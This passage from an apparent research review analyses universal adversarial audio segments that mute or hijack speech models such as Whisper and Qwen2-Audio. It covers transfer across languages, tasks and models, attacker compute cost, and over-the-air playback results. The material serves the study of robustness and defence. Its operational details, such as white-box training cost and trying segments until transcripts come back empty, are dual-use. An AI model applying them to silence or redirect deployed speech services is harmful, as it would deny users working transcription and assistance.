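| Attack | Position of the sound | Loudness limit | Same sound for every recording? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muting Whisper | before the speech | peak of 0.02 | yes | empty output |
| Muting Qwen2-Audio | before the speech | none | yes | empty output |
| Ziv and colleagues | over the speech | peak of 0.02 | yes | exact target phrase |
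| Xie and colleagues | over three seconds of speech | 20 dB below the speech | no | word error rate up by 10 points or more |

If Qwen2-Audio wrote "unlock a door", Ziv and colleagues would count that as a failure, even if the transcript contained none of the speaker's words. Xie and colleagues would count one wrong word in a ten-word transcript as a success if the model otherwise made no mistakes, but anyone trying to mute the model would count it as a failure. To find out whether the end token makes transfer easier, someone would have to train a muting sound and a fixed-phrase sound for the same model, with the same length, position and loudness, and test both on the same datasets.

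### Noise, distance and loudness

Moving from audiobooks to television programmes changes the speakers, microphones, background sounds, speaking style and recording length all at once. A high mute rate on television means that these changes together did little to weaken the attack, but a lower rate doesn't reveal which change was responsible. Raina and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that future work vary the loudness of the speech (as when someone stands far from the microphone), the background noise and the recording conditions separately. Ma, Ziv, Xie and their colleagues, who all published later, don't separate these conditions either, although Xie and colleagues' breakdown by transcript length comes closest.

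The experiments with quieter segments give only indirect evidence about whether the attack works on louder speech. On Qwen2-Audio, cutting the limit from 0.02 to 0.005 barely lowered the mute rate, but Ma and colleagues learned a new segment for each limit. A segment learned at 0.02 might do worse if it were turned down to 0.005 or placed before speech four times as loud.

Noise could interfere by accompanying the speech, as music does in a television programme, or by covering the segment itself. Raina and colleagues warn that background noise could contaminate a very quiet segment. Their dataset tests can't measure that effect because software joins a clean copy of the segment to the front of each file, so even in the noisiest recording the noise starts after the segment ends. If a loudspeaker in the room played the segment, the same noise would cover both the segment and the speech.

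A controlled test could reuse the LibriSpeech recordings and the existing segments. Researchers could add noise at several levels, first to the speech alone and then to both the speech and the segment. Separately, they could change the volume of the speech or simulate a distant microphone. Small.en would be a good model to start with because its segment already fails on some datasets, and the results could show why.

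## Does it still work in other languages and on other tasks?

A sound that mutes English transcription can also stop a model from translating foreign speech, but on Whisper the mute rate ranges from 7.9% to 99.9%. On Qwen2-Audio, a longer and louder sound muted at least 58.7% of recordings in every combination of five languages and three prompts. Only the Qwen2-Audio experiment changes the language and the task separately. In that experiment, changing the language usually lowers the mute rate more than changing the task does, though Chinese is a clear exception.

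### Whisper's translations into English

Raina and colleagues added the 0.64-second segments they had learned on English audiobooks to the start of French, German, Russian and Korean recordings from FLEURS. They set the task tag to "translate", so Whisper should have written English text. Only the four multilingual models can translate. The table gives mute rates, with a simple average in the last column.

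| Model | French | German | Russian | Korean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% | 46.3% |
| small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% | 54.4% |
| medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% | 24.6% |

The first of two trends Raina and colleagues see here is that the attack transfers extremely well on smaller models, while on larger ones the rate can drop below 20%. Transfer weakens after tiny, but not steadily. Base, the second-smallest model, has the lowest rate in the table and a lower average than small. The rate falls with every increase in size for French and German, but rises from base to small for Russian and Korean.

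Their second trend is that success falls as the language gets further from English, so the attack generally transfers better to French than to Korean. This fits base well but the other models poorly. Korean is the easiest of the four languages to mute on small, and French is the hardest on medium. Averaged over all four models, the attack succeeds more often on French than on Korean (59.2% to 45.8%), but without base it succeeds more often on Korean (58.5% to 54.6%). Since there is only one segment per model, a trend that depends on base may reflect a peculiarity of that model's segment.

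These differences are mostly real for these particular segments, because they are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of recordings. FLEURS has 676 French test recordings, enough to estimate a rate to within about four percentage points.

Tiny's high muting rates may also be due to poor translation, which Raina and Gales noted in the smaller models. When a model spreads its probability over many possible first words, the end token can more easily become the most likely choice, which would make muting easier. But base translates poorly too, and the segment fails to mute 92% of its Korean recordings, so poor translation can be only part of the explanation.

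The mute rate may understate the damage in some of these cases. For Korean speech, base writes only 8.0 words per recording on average, even though few of its outputs are empty. Complete translations should average about 22 words, like the English versions of the same sentences. (The paper compares against 14.7 words, which appears to be the length of the Korean transcripts.) On small, the recordings that aren't muted produce about 10 or 11 words from French, German and Russian, and 5 from Korean. The segment may have removed much of the text, or the models may write short translations of these recordings even without it. The paper doesn't give output lengths for translation without the segment, which would distinguish between these explanations.

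### Four changes at once

Raina and colleagues present these figures as transfer across tasks, but the task is only one of the things that changed.

| | When learning the segment | In the translation test |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | LibriSpeech | FLEURS |
| Spoken language | English | French, German, Russian or Korean |
| Language token | English | presumably that of the speech |
| Task tag | transcribe | translate |

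The no-timestamps marker also differs, but it can't be the cause on its own, because it differed in the English tests too and the segments worked there. The dataset alone is also unlikely to be the cause, since these segments muted more than 92% of recordings in every other English dataset. That leaves the spoken language, its token and the task tag.

Take French speech on medium, where the rate falls from 97.8% on English audiobooks to 10.5%. Let $A$ be the mute rate for transcribing English recordings from FLEURS and $B$ the rate for transcribing the French ones. The loss of 87.3 points then splits into three parts:

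$$87.3 = \underbrace{(97.8 - A)}_{\text{dataset}} + \underbrace{(A - B)}_{\text{spoken language and its token}} + \underbrace{(B - 10.5)}_{\text{task tag}}$$

Neither $A$ nor $B$ is known. If $B$ were 90%, the task tag would account for 79.5 of the 87.3 points. If $B$ were 15%, the tag would account for only 4.5 points, and the task would have almost no effect on the result.

The missing test is therefore transcription of the same French, German, Russian and Korean recordings. Raina and colleagues write that they evaluated both transcription and translation on FLEURS, but they report results only for translation. Testing transcription would require no new segments. Another simple test would keep the English audiobooks and change only the tag to "translate". Whisper would probably still write English, so any fall in the mute rate would come from that one token.

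Whisper's encoder receives only audio, so a French recording with the segment in front produces exactly the same encoder output whether the task tag is "transcribe" or "translate". Any effect of the tag must come from the decoder, where the end token competes with the first French word in transcription and the first English word in translation. Changing the spoken language, however, also changes the encoder's output and can even alter how the encoder represents the segment itself.

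### Separating language and prompt on Qwen2-Audio

Ma and colleagues ran the kind of test that is missing for Whisper. They trained one 3.2-second audio segment on English audiobooks with the prompt "Transcribe the speech." and then tested it on five FLEURS languages with three prompts. None of the prompts names the spoken language, so the experiment has no equivalent of Whisper's language token.

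| Prompt | English | French | German | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | 100% | 92.0% | 74.0% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Translate into French | 100% | 92.0% | 58.7% | 88.9% | 99.8% |
| Detect the speaker's gender | 100% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 92.6% | 77.9% |

The mute rate is 100% for English transcription. The next table shows the change, in percentage points, from switching the language and then from also switching the prompt.

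| Step | French | German | Japanese | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language, same prompt | −8.0 | −26.0 | −6.3 | −1.6 | −10.5 |
| Then translate into French | 0.0 | −15.3 | −4.8 | +1.4 | −4.7 |
| Or then detect gender | +2.8 | +9.3 | −1.1 | −20.5 | −2.4 |

Changing the language lowers the attack's success rate more on average than changing the task, but the effects vary widely. For German, asking for a translation lowers the rate by 15.3 points, whereas asking for the speaker's gender raises it by 9.3. For Chinese, changing the language alone barely lowers the rate, but asking for the speaker's gender lowers it by 20.5 points.

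The split also depends on which change is made first. The mute rate for German speech with the translation prompt is 41.3 points below the rate for English transcription. The table changes the language first, which puts 26.0 of those points down to the language and 15.3 to the prompt. If the prompt were changed first, while the speech was still English, the rate would stay at 100% and all 41.3 points would be put down to the language. The prompt therefore lowers the mute rate for German speech but not for English. It might also weaken the attack on English speech, but not enough to keep any recording from being muted.

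In one cell of the table, Qwen2-Audio is asked to translate French speech into French, which is effectively a request for a transcript. The mute rate is 92.0% and the average output is 1.1 words under both this prompt and the transcription prompt. This suggests that the wording of a request matters little when the task stays the same, although this is only one example. Without the French column, the average drop in mute rate under the translation prompt grows to 6.2 points.

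These results also suggest that a language's distance from English doesn't decide how well the attack works. Of the four other languages, German is the most closely related to English, yet it has the lowest mute rate for transcription and translation, while Chinese has the highest. Recording length doesn't explain German's low rate, since the German recordings average 13.0 seconds and the Japanese ones 13.3. On Whisper medium, however, German was the easiest language to mute. As with the English datasets, which recordings resist muting seems to depend on the particular model or segment.

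### New prompts on English speech

In the cleanest test of transfer across tasks, Ma and colleagues kept the LibriSpeech test recordings and changed only the prompt. The segment muted 99.9% of the recordings when they asked for a transcript, 99.7% when they asked for a French translation, and 97.0% when they asked for the speaker's gender. So on this model, a muting segment learned for one task also works on two others.

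The translation prompt also makes almost no difference on the other English datasets, where the mute rate stays within 0.3 points of the rate for transcription. Gender detection is less consistent:

| Prompt | TED talks | BBC television | Artie Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | 97.0% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Detect the speaker's gender | 85.2% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

In their text, Ma and colleagues claim a success rate of over 97% on the English test sets under these two prompts, but they report 85.2% for gender detection on TED talks. At that rate, about 171 of the 1,155 recordings were not muted, compared with about 38 when the model was prompted for a transcript. As with small.en's failures on TED talks, a few speakers could be responsible.

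Average output length is a poor measure of muting for this task, because a complete answer may be a single word. The average for TED talks is only 0.6 words, but that includes the muted recordings, which produce no words. The recordings that escaped muting average about four words each for TED talks and about two for Chinese speech. These could well be full answers, but Ma and colleagues don't report how many were correct.

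### Why a written prompt may differ from a task tag

The adversarial segment for Qwen2-Audio transfers much better than those for Whisper's larger models, but this may be because it is longer and louder. Ma and colleagues didn't test a quieter segment under other prompts, so the comparison can't show whether a written prompt protects a model less than a task tag does.

Changing the task may affect the attack more in Whisper than in a language model. Whisper learned just two tasks, and for foreign speech the task tag determines the language of nearly every word in the output. Switching the tag could substantially change the decoder's state at the first position, where the adversarial segment has to work. A language model learned to end its replies after a huge variety of requests, so a sound that triggers its end token may depend less on the exact request.

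A written prompt can also make muting harder if the first word of the reply is very predictable. Suppose the segment gives the end token a score of 10. When the best first word of a transcript scores 8, greedy search picks the end token and the output is empty. But if the prompt asks for the speaker's gender, "The" might score 11 as the start of a stock answer, so greedy search picks it and the model replies. This might explain some of the failures on gender detection, but not why they are concentrated in TED talks and Chinese speech.

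Each task in the Qwen2-Audio experiment had only one English wording, so the results don't cover the variety of requests users write. The attack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* does work across many requests. Its reported average success rates on instructions not used to create the sounds range from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. However, this attack tailors each sound to one recording and aims for a chosen response rather than an empty one.

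### Question answering, summaries and spoken dialogue

Nobody appears to have published a test of a universal muting segment on question answering, summarising, spoken dialogue, emotion recognition or conversations of several turns. Studies from 2026 come close, but each differs from such a test in an essential way.

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) learned one fixed disturbance for the soundtracks of many videos. They targeted VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about a video using both picture and sound. They aimed for wrong answers rather than silence, and measured the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong. The datasets were AVQA (multiple-choice questions), Music-AVQA (short-answer questions about musical performances) and AVSD (video summaries).

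| Learned on | Aim of the disturbance | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVQA | all six objectives combined | 96.0% | 13.8% | 59.5% |
| AVQA | change the audio encoder's output | 89.1% | 12.9% | 57.0% |
| AVQA | make the correct answer less probable | 10.3% | 10.7% | 50.4% |
| Music-AVQA | change the audio encoder's output | 2.3% | 89.1% | 24.6% |

Much of the 59.5% on AVSD probably doesn't depend on a strong attack, so it may overstate how well the attack transfers from answering questions to summarising. The disturbance in the third row barely works on AVQA but still achieves 50.4% on AVSD, and the other objectives that do poorly on AVQA achieve between 41% and 50% on AVSD. One possible reason is that a language model judges the summaries, and even small changes in wording may turn its verdict from correct to incorrect.

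Transfer between the two question-answering datasets is far worse, at 13.8% in one direction and 2.3% in the other. The datasets differ in both their soundtracks and the form of their answers, so this comparison also mixes several changes. The model can also see the unaltered picture and may not need the sound to answer. That would not hinder a muting segment in the same way, because an end token at the start removes the answer whatever the picture contains.

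Some newer spoken dialogue models are full-duplex, which means that they listen and speak at the same time. They produce audio codes continuously, including codes for silence, so a single end token can't mute them for good. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) instead made the silence codes more probable at every step. They attacked an agent modelled on Moshi, an open full-duplex system, and counted an attack as successful if the agent was active in fewer than 5% of frames for ten seconds. At the codec's rate of 12.5 frames per second, that allows at most 6 active frames out of 125.

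They succeeded in 88.4% of trials against the undefended agent, so muting is possible even when it takes more than a hundred predictions instead of one. But they fitted a new disturbance to each recording, with full access to the model, and used only English conversations. The result doesn't show how often a sound learned in advance would mute the agent, or how often muting would work in another language.

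Models that take turns do have an end token, and sound can also make it less probable. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used this to keep models generating output, mostly meaningless silence, which wasted computing time. On LFM2.5-Audio, a small spoken-dialogue model, the average reply grew from 198 tokens to 942, with a maximum of 1,024. On the larger Fun-Audio-Chat, it grew from 214 to 920. Replies reached the maximum for 87% of recordings on the first model and 84% on the second.

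When Cheng and colleagues removed the part of their objective that directly lowers the end token's score, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 12%. The end token is therefore an effective target in dialogue models too. But their attack, like the one on the Moshi-style agent, needs the user's recording before it can compute the disturbance.

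## Does it work on other models?

A muting audio segment learned on one Whisper model had no effect on any other model in the tests by Raina and colleagues. They tried the segment for tiny on base, small and medium, and the segment for medium on the three smaller models. The mute rate was 0.0% in all six trials, the same as for random noise, and the average transcript was no shorter than without a segment. A seventh trial, from tiny.en to base.en, also gave 0.0%.

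The models do share some weaknesses, though. An attacker who trains one audio segment on several models at once can mute two of them, and sounds that only cause errors work across models much more often than sounds that mute them.

### Why each model might need its own sound

Raina and colleagues explain the failures with the vectors that each model stores for its tokens. In greedy search, the token whose vector $\mathbf{w}$ gives the highest product with the decoder's vector $\mathbf{q}$ wins. Their argument has five steps:

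1. To produce a certain token, a sound should ideally make $\mathbf{q}$ resemble that token's vector.
2. Tokens with similar vectors should therefore have similar sounds.
3. A word like "zoo" sounds the same whichever model processes it, so its position relative to other words should be about the same in every model.
4. If one sound could evoke the end token in every model, the end token's position among the words should be just as stable.
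5. If its position changes from model to model, each model has its own sound for it.

The vectors of two models can't be compared directly, because each model size uses a different number of values. Raina and colleagues instead list how similar a token $r$ is to every word-like token within one model $\theta_m$, make the same list for a second model $\theta_n$, and measure the distance between the lists:

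$$\boldsymbol{\rho}(r;\theta) = \big(\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_i^{\top}\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_r\big)_{i \in \mathcal{D}}, \qquad s(r;\theta_m,\theta_n) = \lVert \boldsymbol{\rho}(r;\theta_m) - \boldsymbol{\rho}(r;\theta_n) \rVert_2$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ is a token's vector scaled to length one, so each product is a cosine similarity. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tokens that begin with a Roman letter or a digit, which the researchers treat as the tokens with a real sound.

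As an invented example, let $\mathcal{D}$ contain only "zoo", "hi" and "girl". If the similarities of "boy" to these words are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in one model and 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65 in another, the distance between the two lists is 0.07. If the end token's similarities are 0.3, 0.0 and 0.1 in the first model and −0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 in the second, the distance is 0.57. Real distances are larger because the lists are much longer.

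Words also move a little between models, so the criterion needs some tolerance. Raina and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ two standard deviations above the average distance for word-like tokens:

$$\tau(\theta_m,\theta_n) = \operatorname{mean}_{r \in \mathcal{D}}\, s(r;\theta_m,\theta_n) + 2 \cdot \operatorname{sd}_{r \in \mathcal{D}}\, s(r;\theta_m,\theta_n)$$

For tiny.en and base.en, the average distance is 3.50 and the standard deviation is 1.40, which gives a threshold of 3.50 + 2 × 1.40 = 6.30. The end token's distance is 12.13, nearly twice the threshold, so this pair fails.

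In all four multilingual models, the five tokens closest to "zoo" include "Z", "j" and "ch". But no token is among the end token's five closest in more than one model. Those five include "Male" and "Pro" in tiny, "Arin" and "JIN" in base, "WW" and "pleasant" in small, and "Everyone" and "sound" in medium.

The neighbours also show a weakness in step 2. In three of the four models, "girl" is the second-closest token to "boy", although the words sound nothing alike. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbours are similar in meaning or subject, so the distance measures more than sound. Step 1 is also stricter than necessary, because the model outputs the end token whenever its score is the highest, even if $\mathbf{q}$ is far from that token's vector. The comparison leaves out the encoder and almost all of the decoder, which determine how a sound becomes $\mathbf{q}$. Two models could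 therefore place the end token identically among the words and still require different sounds to produce it.

### Training one sound on several models

Raina and colleagues also trained segments on two, three or four English-only models at once. They started training either from random values or from a segment that already muted one of the models, and reported the best of three attempts. The table shows mute rates.

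| Models used in training | Starting point | tiny.en | base.en | small.en | medium.en |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en, base.en | random | 99.4% | 0.0% | – | – |
| tiny.en, base.en | segment for base.en | 0.0% | 98.8% | – | – |
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en | random | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0.0% | – |
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en | segment for small.en | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | – |
| all four | random | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

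Two of the five segments mute two models each. The one in the third row mutes both tiny.en and base.en on at least 97.5% of recordings, and the other mutes both tiny.en and medium.en on at least 93.4%. These minimums assume the worst case, in which a segment never fails on both models for the same recording. Running several models side by side may therefore not block the attack.

The first row shows that training can easily miss a segment that works on more than one model. Training on tiny.en and base.en alone didn't produce a segment that worked on both, but adding small.en did, even though small.en itself was unaffected. Longer training may have helped, rather than the third model. Raina and colleagues trained each joint segment for as long as its most demanding model needs, and small.en needs three times as long as the other two. Training the two-model segment for that long would show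 whether its training had stopped too early.

The result of joint training also depends on the starting segment. When training starts from the segment made for base.en or the one made for small.en, the result still mutes only that model. Changing the segment to work on a second model may at first weaken its effect on the original one, which would keep training close to the starting segment.

### Does the distance predict which models share a sound?

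We can use the joint training results to check the criterion. The next table gives the computed threshold for all 12 model pairs that Raina and colleagues compared, alongside their experimental results. For the English-only models, the result is whether joint training found one segment that worked on both. For the multilingual models, it is the mute rate when they used one model's segment on the other.

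| Pair | End token's distance | Words' distance | Threshold | Passes? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en, base.en | 12.13 | 3.50 ± 1.40 | 6.30 | no | shared segment found |
| tiny.en, small.en | 13.29 | 4.13 ± 1.80 | 7.73 | no | none found |
| tiny.en, medium.en | 9.14 | 3.20 ± 1.37 | 5.94 | no | shared segment found |
| base.en, small.en | 19.72 | 5.61 ± 1.93 | 9.47 | no | none found |
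| base.en, medium.en | 6.65 | 4.32 ± 1.42 | 7.16 | yes | none found |
| small.en, medium.en | 13.40 | 3.81 ± 1.78 | 7.37 | no | none found |
| tiny, base | 6.54 | 1.24 ± 0.35 | 1.94 | no | 0% |
| tiny, small | 4.57 | 5.46 ± 1.22 | 7.90 | yes | 0% |
| tiny, medium | 4.21 | 6.16 ± 2.04 | 10.24 | yes | 0% in both directions |
| base, small | 9.67 | 5.51 ± 1.19 | 7.89 | no | not tried |
| base, medium | 9.41 | 7.27 ± 2.12 | 11.51 | yes | 0% |
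| small, medium | 3.52 | 3.03 ± 1.57 | 6.17 | yes | 0% |

The criterion does no better than chance on the English-only models. It matches the outcome for the three pairs that include small.en but not for the other three. Both pairs with a shared segment fail the criterion by a wide margin, and the only pair that passes has no known shared segment.

Four of the six multilingual pairs pass, and five of the six failed trials were on those pairs. Raina and colleagues write that the end token is far less consistent across models than tokens with a real sound. That is true of the English-only models, but between the multilingual tiny and small models, and between tiny and medium, the end token's position changes less than the average word's.

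However, the multilingual failures don't refute the criterion, because it concerns a different question. Let $M_A$ be the set of all segments that mute model $A$, and $\hat{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}_A$ the one that training on $A$ happened to find. Then there are two separate claims:

$$\underbrace{M_A \cap M_B \neq \emptyset}_{\text{a shared sound exists}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\hat{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}_A \in M_B}_{\text{this sound carries over}}$$

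If a particular sound trained on one model also mutes another, then a shared sound exists, but a shared sound can exist even if trained sounds rarely carry over. For example, if one in a thousand of the sounds that mute tiny also muted medium, a segment trained on tiny alone would almost never mute medium. The criterion predicts that a shared sound exists, while the six trials tested whether particular sounds carry over.

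Joint training is the better test, and it contradicts Raina and colleagues' conclusion that large distances mean little potential for transfer. They state their criterion as a sufficient condition, so a shared sound should exist if the distance is below the threshold. A failed search can't disprove that, because base.en and medium.en might still share a sound that nobody has found. But their conclusion also requires that no shared sound exists above the threshold, and two of their own segments show that this is false.

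The threshold may be part of the problem, because it is more lenient when the two models' word positions are less similar. Tiny and base have the most similar word positions of all 12 pairs, so their threshold is only 1.94 and the end token's distance of 6.54 fails. Base and medium have the least similar word positions, so a distance of 9.41 passes.

A segment trained on one Whisper size doesn't work on another. This may not be because the end token has no pronunciation. A useful control would be to train a segment that makes Whisper tiny write "zoo" and then try it on Whisper base. If that segment also failed, artificial sounds would be specific to one model even when the token has a real sound.

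### Sounds that only cause errors

Other attacks transfer between models much better, but they have an easier goal. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) aimed to make unseen models get more than half of the characters in a transcript wrong. They used DeepSpeech2, an open recogniser, to fit a separate noise to each of 200 audiobook recordings, then submitted the results to two Chinese commercial services and Whisper large-v3. The table gives success rates for three older attack methods, first in their original form and then with the paper's proposed addition.

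| Attack method | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 12.5% → 38.5% | 26.0% → 62.0% | 29.5% → 60.0% |
| Y&S | 22.0% → 40.5% | 36.5% → 64.5% | 38.5% → 60.0% |
| FAAG | 5.0% → 27.5% | 20.5% → 41.0% | 10.5% → 42.0% |

The addition makes the attacked recording resemble a real recording of another sentence in its basic acoustic features. Jin and colleagues found that features from the lower layers of a speech model improve transfer more than those from higher layers, which depend more on how developers trained that model. The addition doesn't make the noise louder for C&W, so loudness can't explain the gain there, but it makes FAAG's noise almost 2 decibels louder relative to the speech, which could account for part of the improvement.

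A muting attack can't use this route in the same form, because there is no recording of the end token for the sound to resemble. An attacker could use silence as the target instead, but real silence doesn't reliably make Whisper's output empty.

The noises in that experiment were also not universal. The fixed disturbance in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, by Jin and colleagues, is closer to muting in this respect. They learned it on DeepSpeech2 and counted a success when at least half of the characters were wrong. The success rates on seven other systems were:

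| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% |
| Amazon | 77.8% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.2% |
| MooER | 80.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85.4% |

The figures in the table are for a disturbance that targeted the phrase "open the door" on DeepSpeech2. Across ten target phrases, the success rate on iFlytek ranged from 55.9% to 81.9% and averaged 70.6%, so "open the door" is one of the more successful phrases on that service.

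The adversarial audio still damages iFlytek's transcripts, but the target phrase doesn't seem to carry over. None of the five iFlytek transcripts the paper prints contains "open the door". For example, one speaker's "I decided it is going to be William" became "no I have it is going to be all you".

That difference probably explains much of the contrast with muting. Almost any strong disturbance of a second model's representation will produce some wrong words, since many different transcripts count as wrong, but muting requires the model to choose one particular token at one particular position. Jin and colleagues' results can't show how often their disturbance muted a commercial service, because they removed recordings for which the service returned nothing.

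Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) pursued a more specific goal in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. They added noise to speech so that its translation would mean a chosen hostile sentence, such as "Are you insane?" At the middle of three noise levels, they succeeded on 52 of 60 recordings with Seamless Large, 57 with Medium, 54 with M4T v2 and 49 with Expressive.

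Liu and colleagues' result shows that their method works on all four models, which they describe as evidence of generalisability. It doesn't show that a noise made for one model works on another. They appear to have computed new noises for each model, since the attack requires access to the target model's weights and succeeded more often on Medium than on Large, their default target. Raina and colleagues' method similarly works on eight Whisper models when each gets its own segment.

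The attack does transfer between output languages within one model. Noises trained to produce the hostile sentence in English also produced it in Italian for 14 of 60 recordings and in Spanish for 22. Training the noises on English, Mandarin, German and French together raised those numbers to 53 and 55, although the training included neither Italian nor Spanish.

Training a segment on several models might similarly help it work on others. Raina and colleagues tested each joint segment only on the models they had used to train it, so we don't know whether the segment that mutes tiny.en and base.en also works on medium.en. The analogy with languages is loose, because a translation model uses the same weights for all its languages, while separate Whisper models don't share weights. But the test needs no further training, and if it succeeded, an attacker could prepare a sound for a model whose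 weights are secret.

### Fine-tuned copies of public models

Many organisations fine-tune a public model on their own recordings and keep the new weights private, so an attacker has the original but not the copy. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much protection this offers. The researchers computed noises on four public recognisers and added them to speech given to copies fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, without querying the copies beforehand. The table gives word error rates for the two Whisper models.

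| Public model | Language | Copy, no attack | Copy, attacked | Public model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | Polish | 9.6% | 86.7% | 118.1% |
| medium | Portuguese | 12.5% | 83.6% | 147.9% |
| medium | Arabic | 24.7% | 110.0% | 164.2% |
| large-v3-turbo | Polish | 9.6% | 68.4% | 128.0% |
| large-v3-turbo | Portuguese | 12.6% | 75.8% | 158.6% |
| large-v3-turbo | Arabic | 24.9% | 106.1% | 158.4% |

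Across all four recognisers and three languages, the attack raised the fine-tuned copies' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The same noises produced an average of about 136% on the public models, so the attack is weaker after fine-tuning but still makes the transcripts almost useless. The noises were at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech. Nafez and colleagues report that the effect persists after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

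Their defence, which trains the copy to withstand noises made on the public model, lowers the error rate under attack to 27.8%. It works less well if the attacker knows about it and fine-tunes a substitute in the same way. With the defence in place, the Polish copy of Whisper medium has an error rate of 24.2% under noises from the public model and 44.1% under noises from such a substitute. This is further evidence that noises transfer much better from a model closely related to the target than from an unrelated one.

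Each of these noises was fitted to a single recording and aimed at causing errors of any kind. Where the error rate exceeded 100%, the model must have output some words. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a muting segment would transfer to another model, but it might, because a fine-tuned copy starts with the same weights as the original, including the same vector for the end token. As with a new dataset, the outcome would probably depend on how much higher the end token scores than the highest-scoring first word.

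A test on fine-tuned models would have to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of language. The segment for Whisper medium already did poorly when the model was translating foreign speech, so if it failed on a copy fine-tuned on Polish, the cause might be the language rather than the new weights. Running the original model on the same Polish recordings would settle this, as would starting with a copy fine-tuned on English.

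### Models with the same encoder

Models that share an encoder are less closely linked than models that share an origin, because only half of the network is the same. Raina and colleagues' zero-transfer results don't cover this case, since every Whisper size has its own encoder. Qwen2-Audio and Whisper large-v3 would be a suitable pair to test. If developers leave the shared encoder unchanged, both systems produce the same encoder output from the same recording.

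The result depends on how the segment works. If it makes the encoder's output look as though there were nothing left to transcribe, both systems might stop immediately. If it exploits the way Whisper's decoder reads that output, it should not stop a language model with a different end token. Ziv and colleagues' encoder-only attack gives little guidance here because they could copy the encoder's output for a spoken phrase, but the end token has no corresponding encoder output.

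Length is another obstacle. A 0.64-second sound didn't mute Qwen2-Audio even when Ma and colleagues trained it on that model, so a segment made for Whisper medium would probably be too short. Transfer from Qwen2-Audio to Whisper looks more promising. Their 3.2-second segment muted nearly all recordings on Qwen2-Audio, and anyone who has it could test it on Whisper large-v3 by placing it before speech, without training a new one. Large-v3 and large-v3-turbo would be another good pair to try, because they differ mainly in decoder size.

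## How far does the weakness reach in deployed systems, and what reduces it?

The attack is most practical against a service that runs an unmodified public model on uploaded files, because the attacker can download the weights and join the sound to the speech exactly as the experiments did. Nobody has shown that a muting segment works when played through a loudspeaker, although similar sounds do. Researchers have studied defences much less than attacks, and the only published test of a defence against a muting segment appears to be on a single small Whisper model.

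### What an attacker needs

The attacker needs white-box access while learning the sound, which is easy to get for Whisper, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech because their weights are public. Fine-tuning a public model and keeping the result private gives a company limited protection, since noises that only cause errors still work on the private model.

The computing cost is small. Raina and colleagues give the time that one Nvidia A100 chip needs to learn a segment for each size of Whisper:

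| Model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| tiny | 0.45 |
| base | 0.92 |
| small | 2.6 |
| medium | 8.4 |

Wong and Shen limited training to 45 minutes on an Nvidia A40 and still muted every test recording on tiny.en. The segment is universal, meaning the same one is used for every recording, so it only has to be trained once.

The attacker also needs a segment learned on the same model the service runs, because segments learned on one Whisper size did nothing on another. But learning one segment for each of the four sizes in the table takes only about 12.4 GPU-hours, plus any repeat runs. If the service shows its transcripts to users, the attacker can try each segment until one produces an empty transcript.

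In all the muting experiments, software added an exact copy of the segment to the start of the recording. Someone uploading a file can do the same, but someone who wants to mute a phone or a meeting recorder across a room has to play the segment through the air, which changes it.

### Loudspeakers, compression and long recordings

A loudspeaker and a microphone each weaken some frequencies, and the room adds echoes and noise. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, measured how much these distortions affect a sound that makes Qwen2-Audio output a chosen phrase, such as "Hey Qwen". They played four-second sounds on a laptop, recorded them with an iPhone and gave the recordings to the model. The sounds differed in which distortions the researchers had simulated while training them.

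| Distortions in training | Success through the air |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| shifts in time | 0% |
| shifts in time, added noise | 0% |
| shifts in time, missing frequency bands | 70% |
| all three | 100% |

Each percentage is based on only ten outputs, but the difference between 0% and 100% is clear. Raina and colleagues did not simulate any of these distortions for their Whisper segments, so those segments might well fail if someone played them in a room.

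A muting segment trained for playback would probably work better. Liu and colleagues list the 2024 muting and task-control attacks as not shown over the air. They trained their own prefixes, however, with echoes measured in real rooms, random filters, noise and up to two seconds of silence on either side. The table gives these prefixes' success rates for putting a phrase before the transcript and for replacing the whole transcript. Omnilingual is a Meta speech model with a language model as its decoder.

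| Place | Background noise | Added phrase, Whisper base | Replaced transcript, Whisper base | Replaced transcript, Omnilingual 300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42 dB | 92% | 90% | 96.7% |
| Apartment | 60 dB | 90% | 85% | 91.7% |
| Car, engine off | 46 dB | 97% | – | 96.7% |
| Car, idling | 50 dB | 100% | – | 93.3% |
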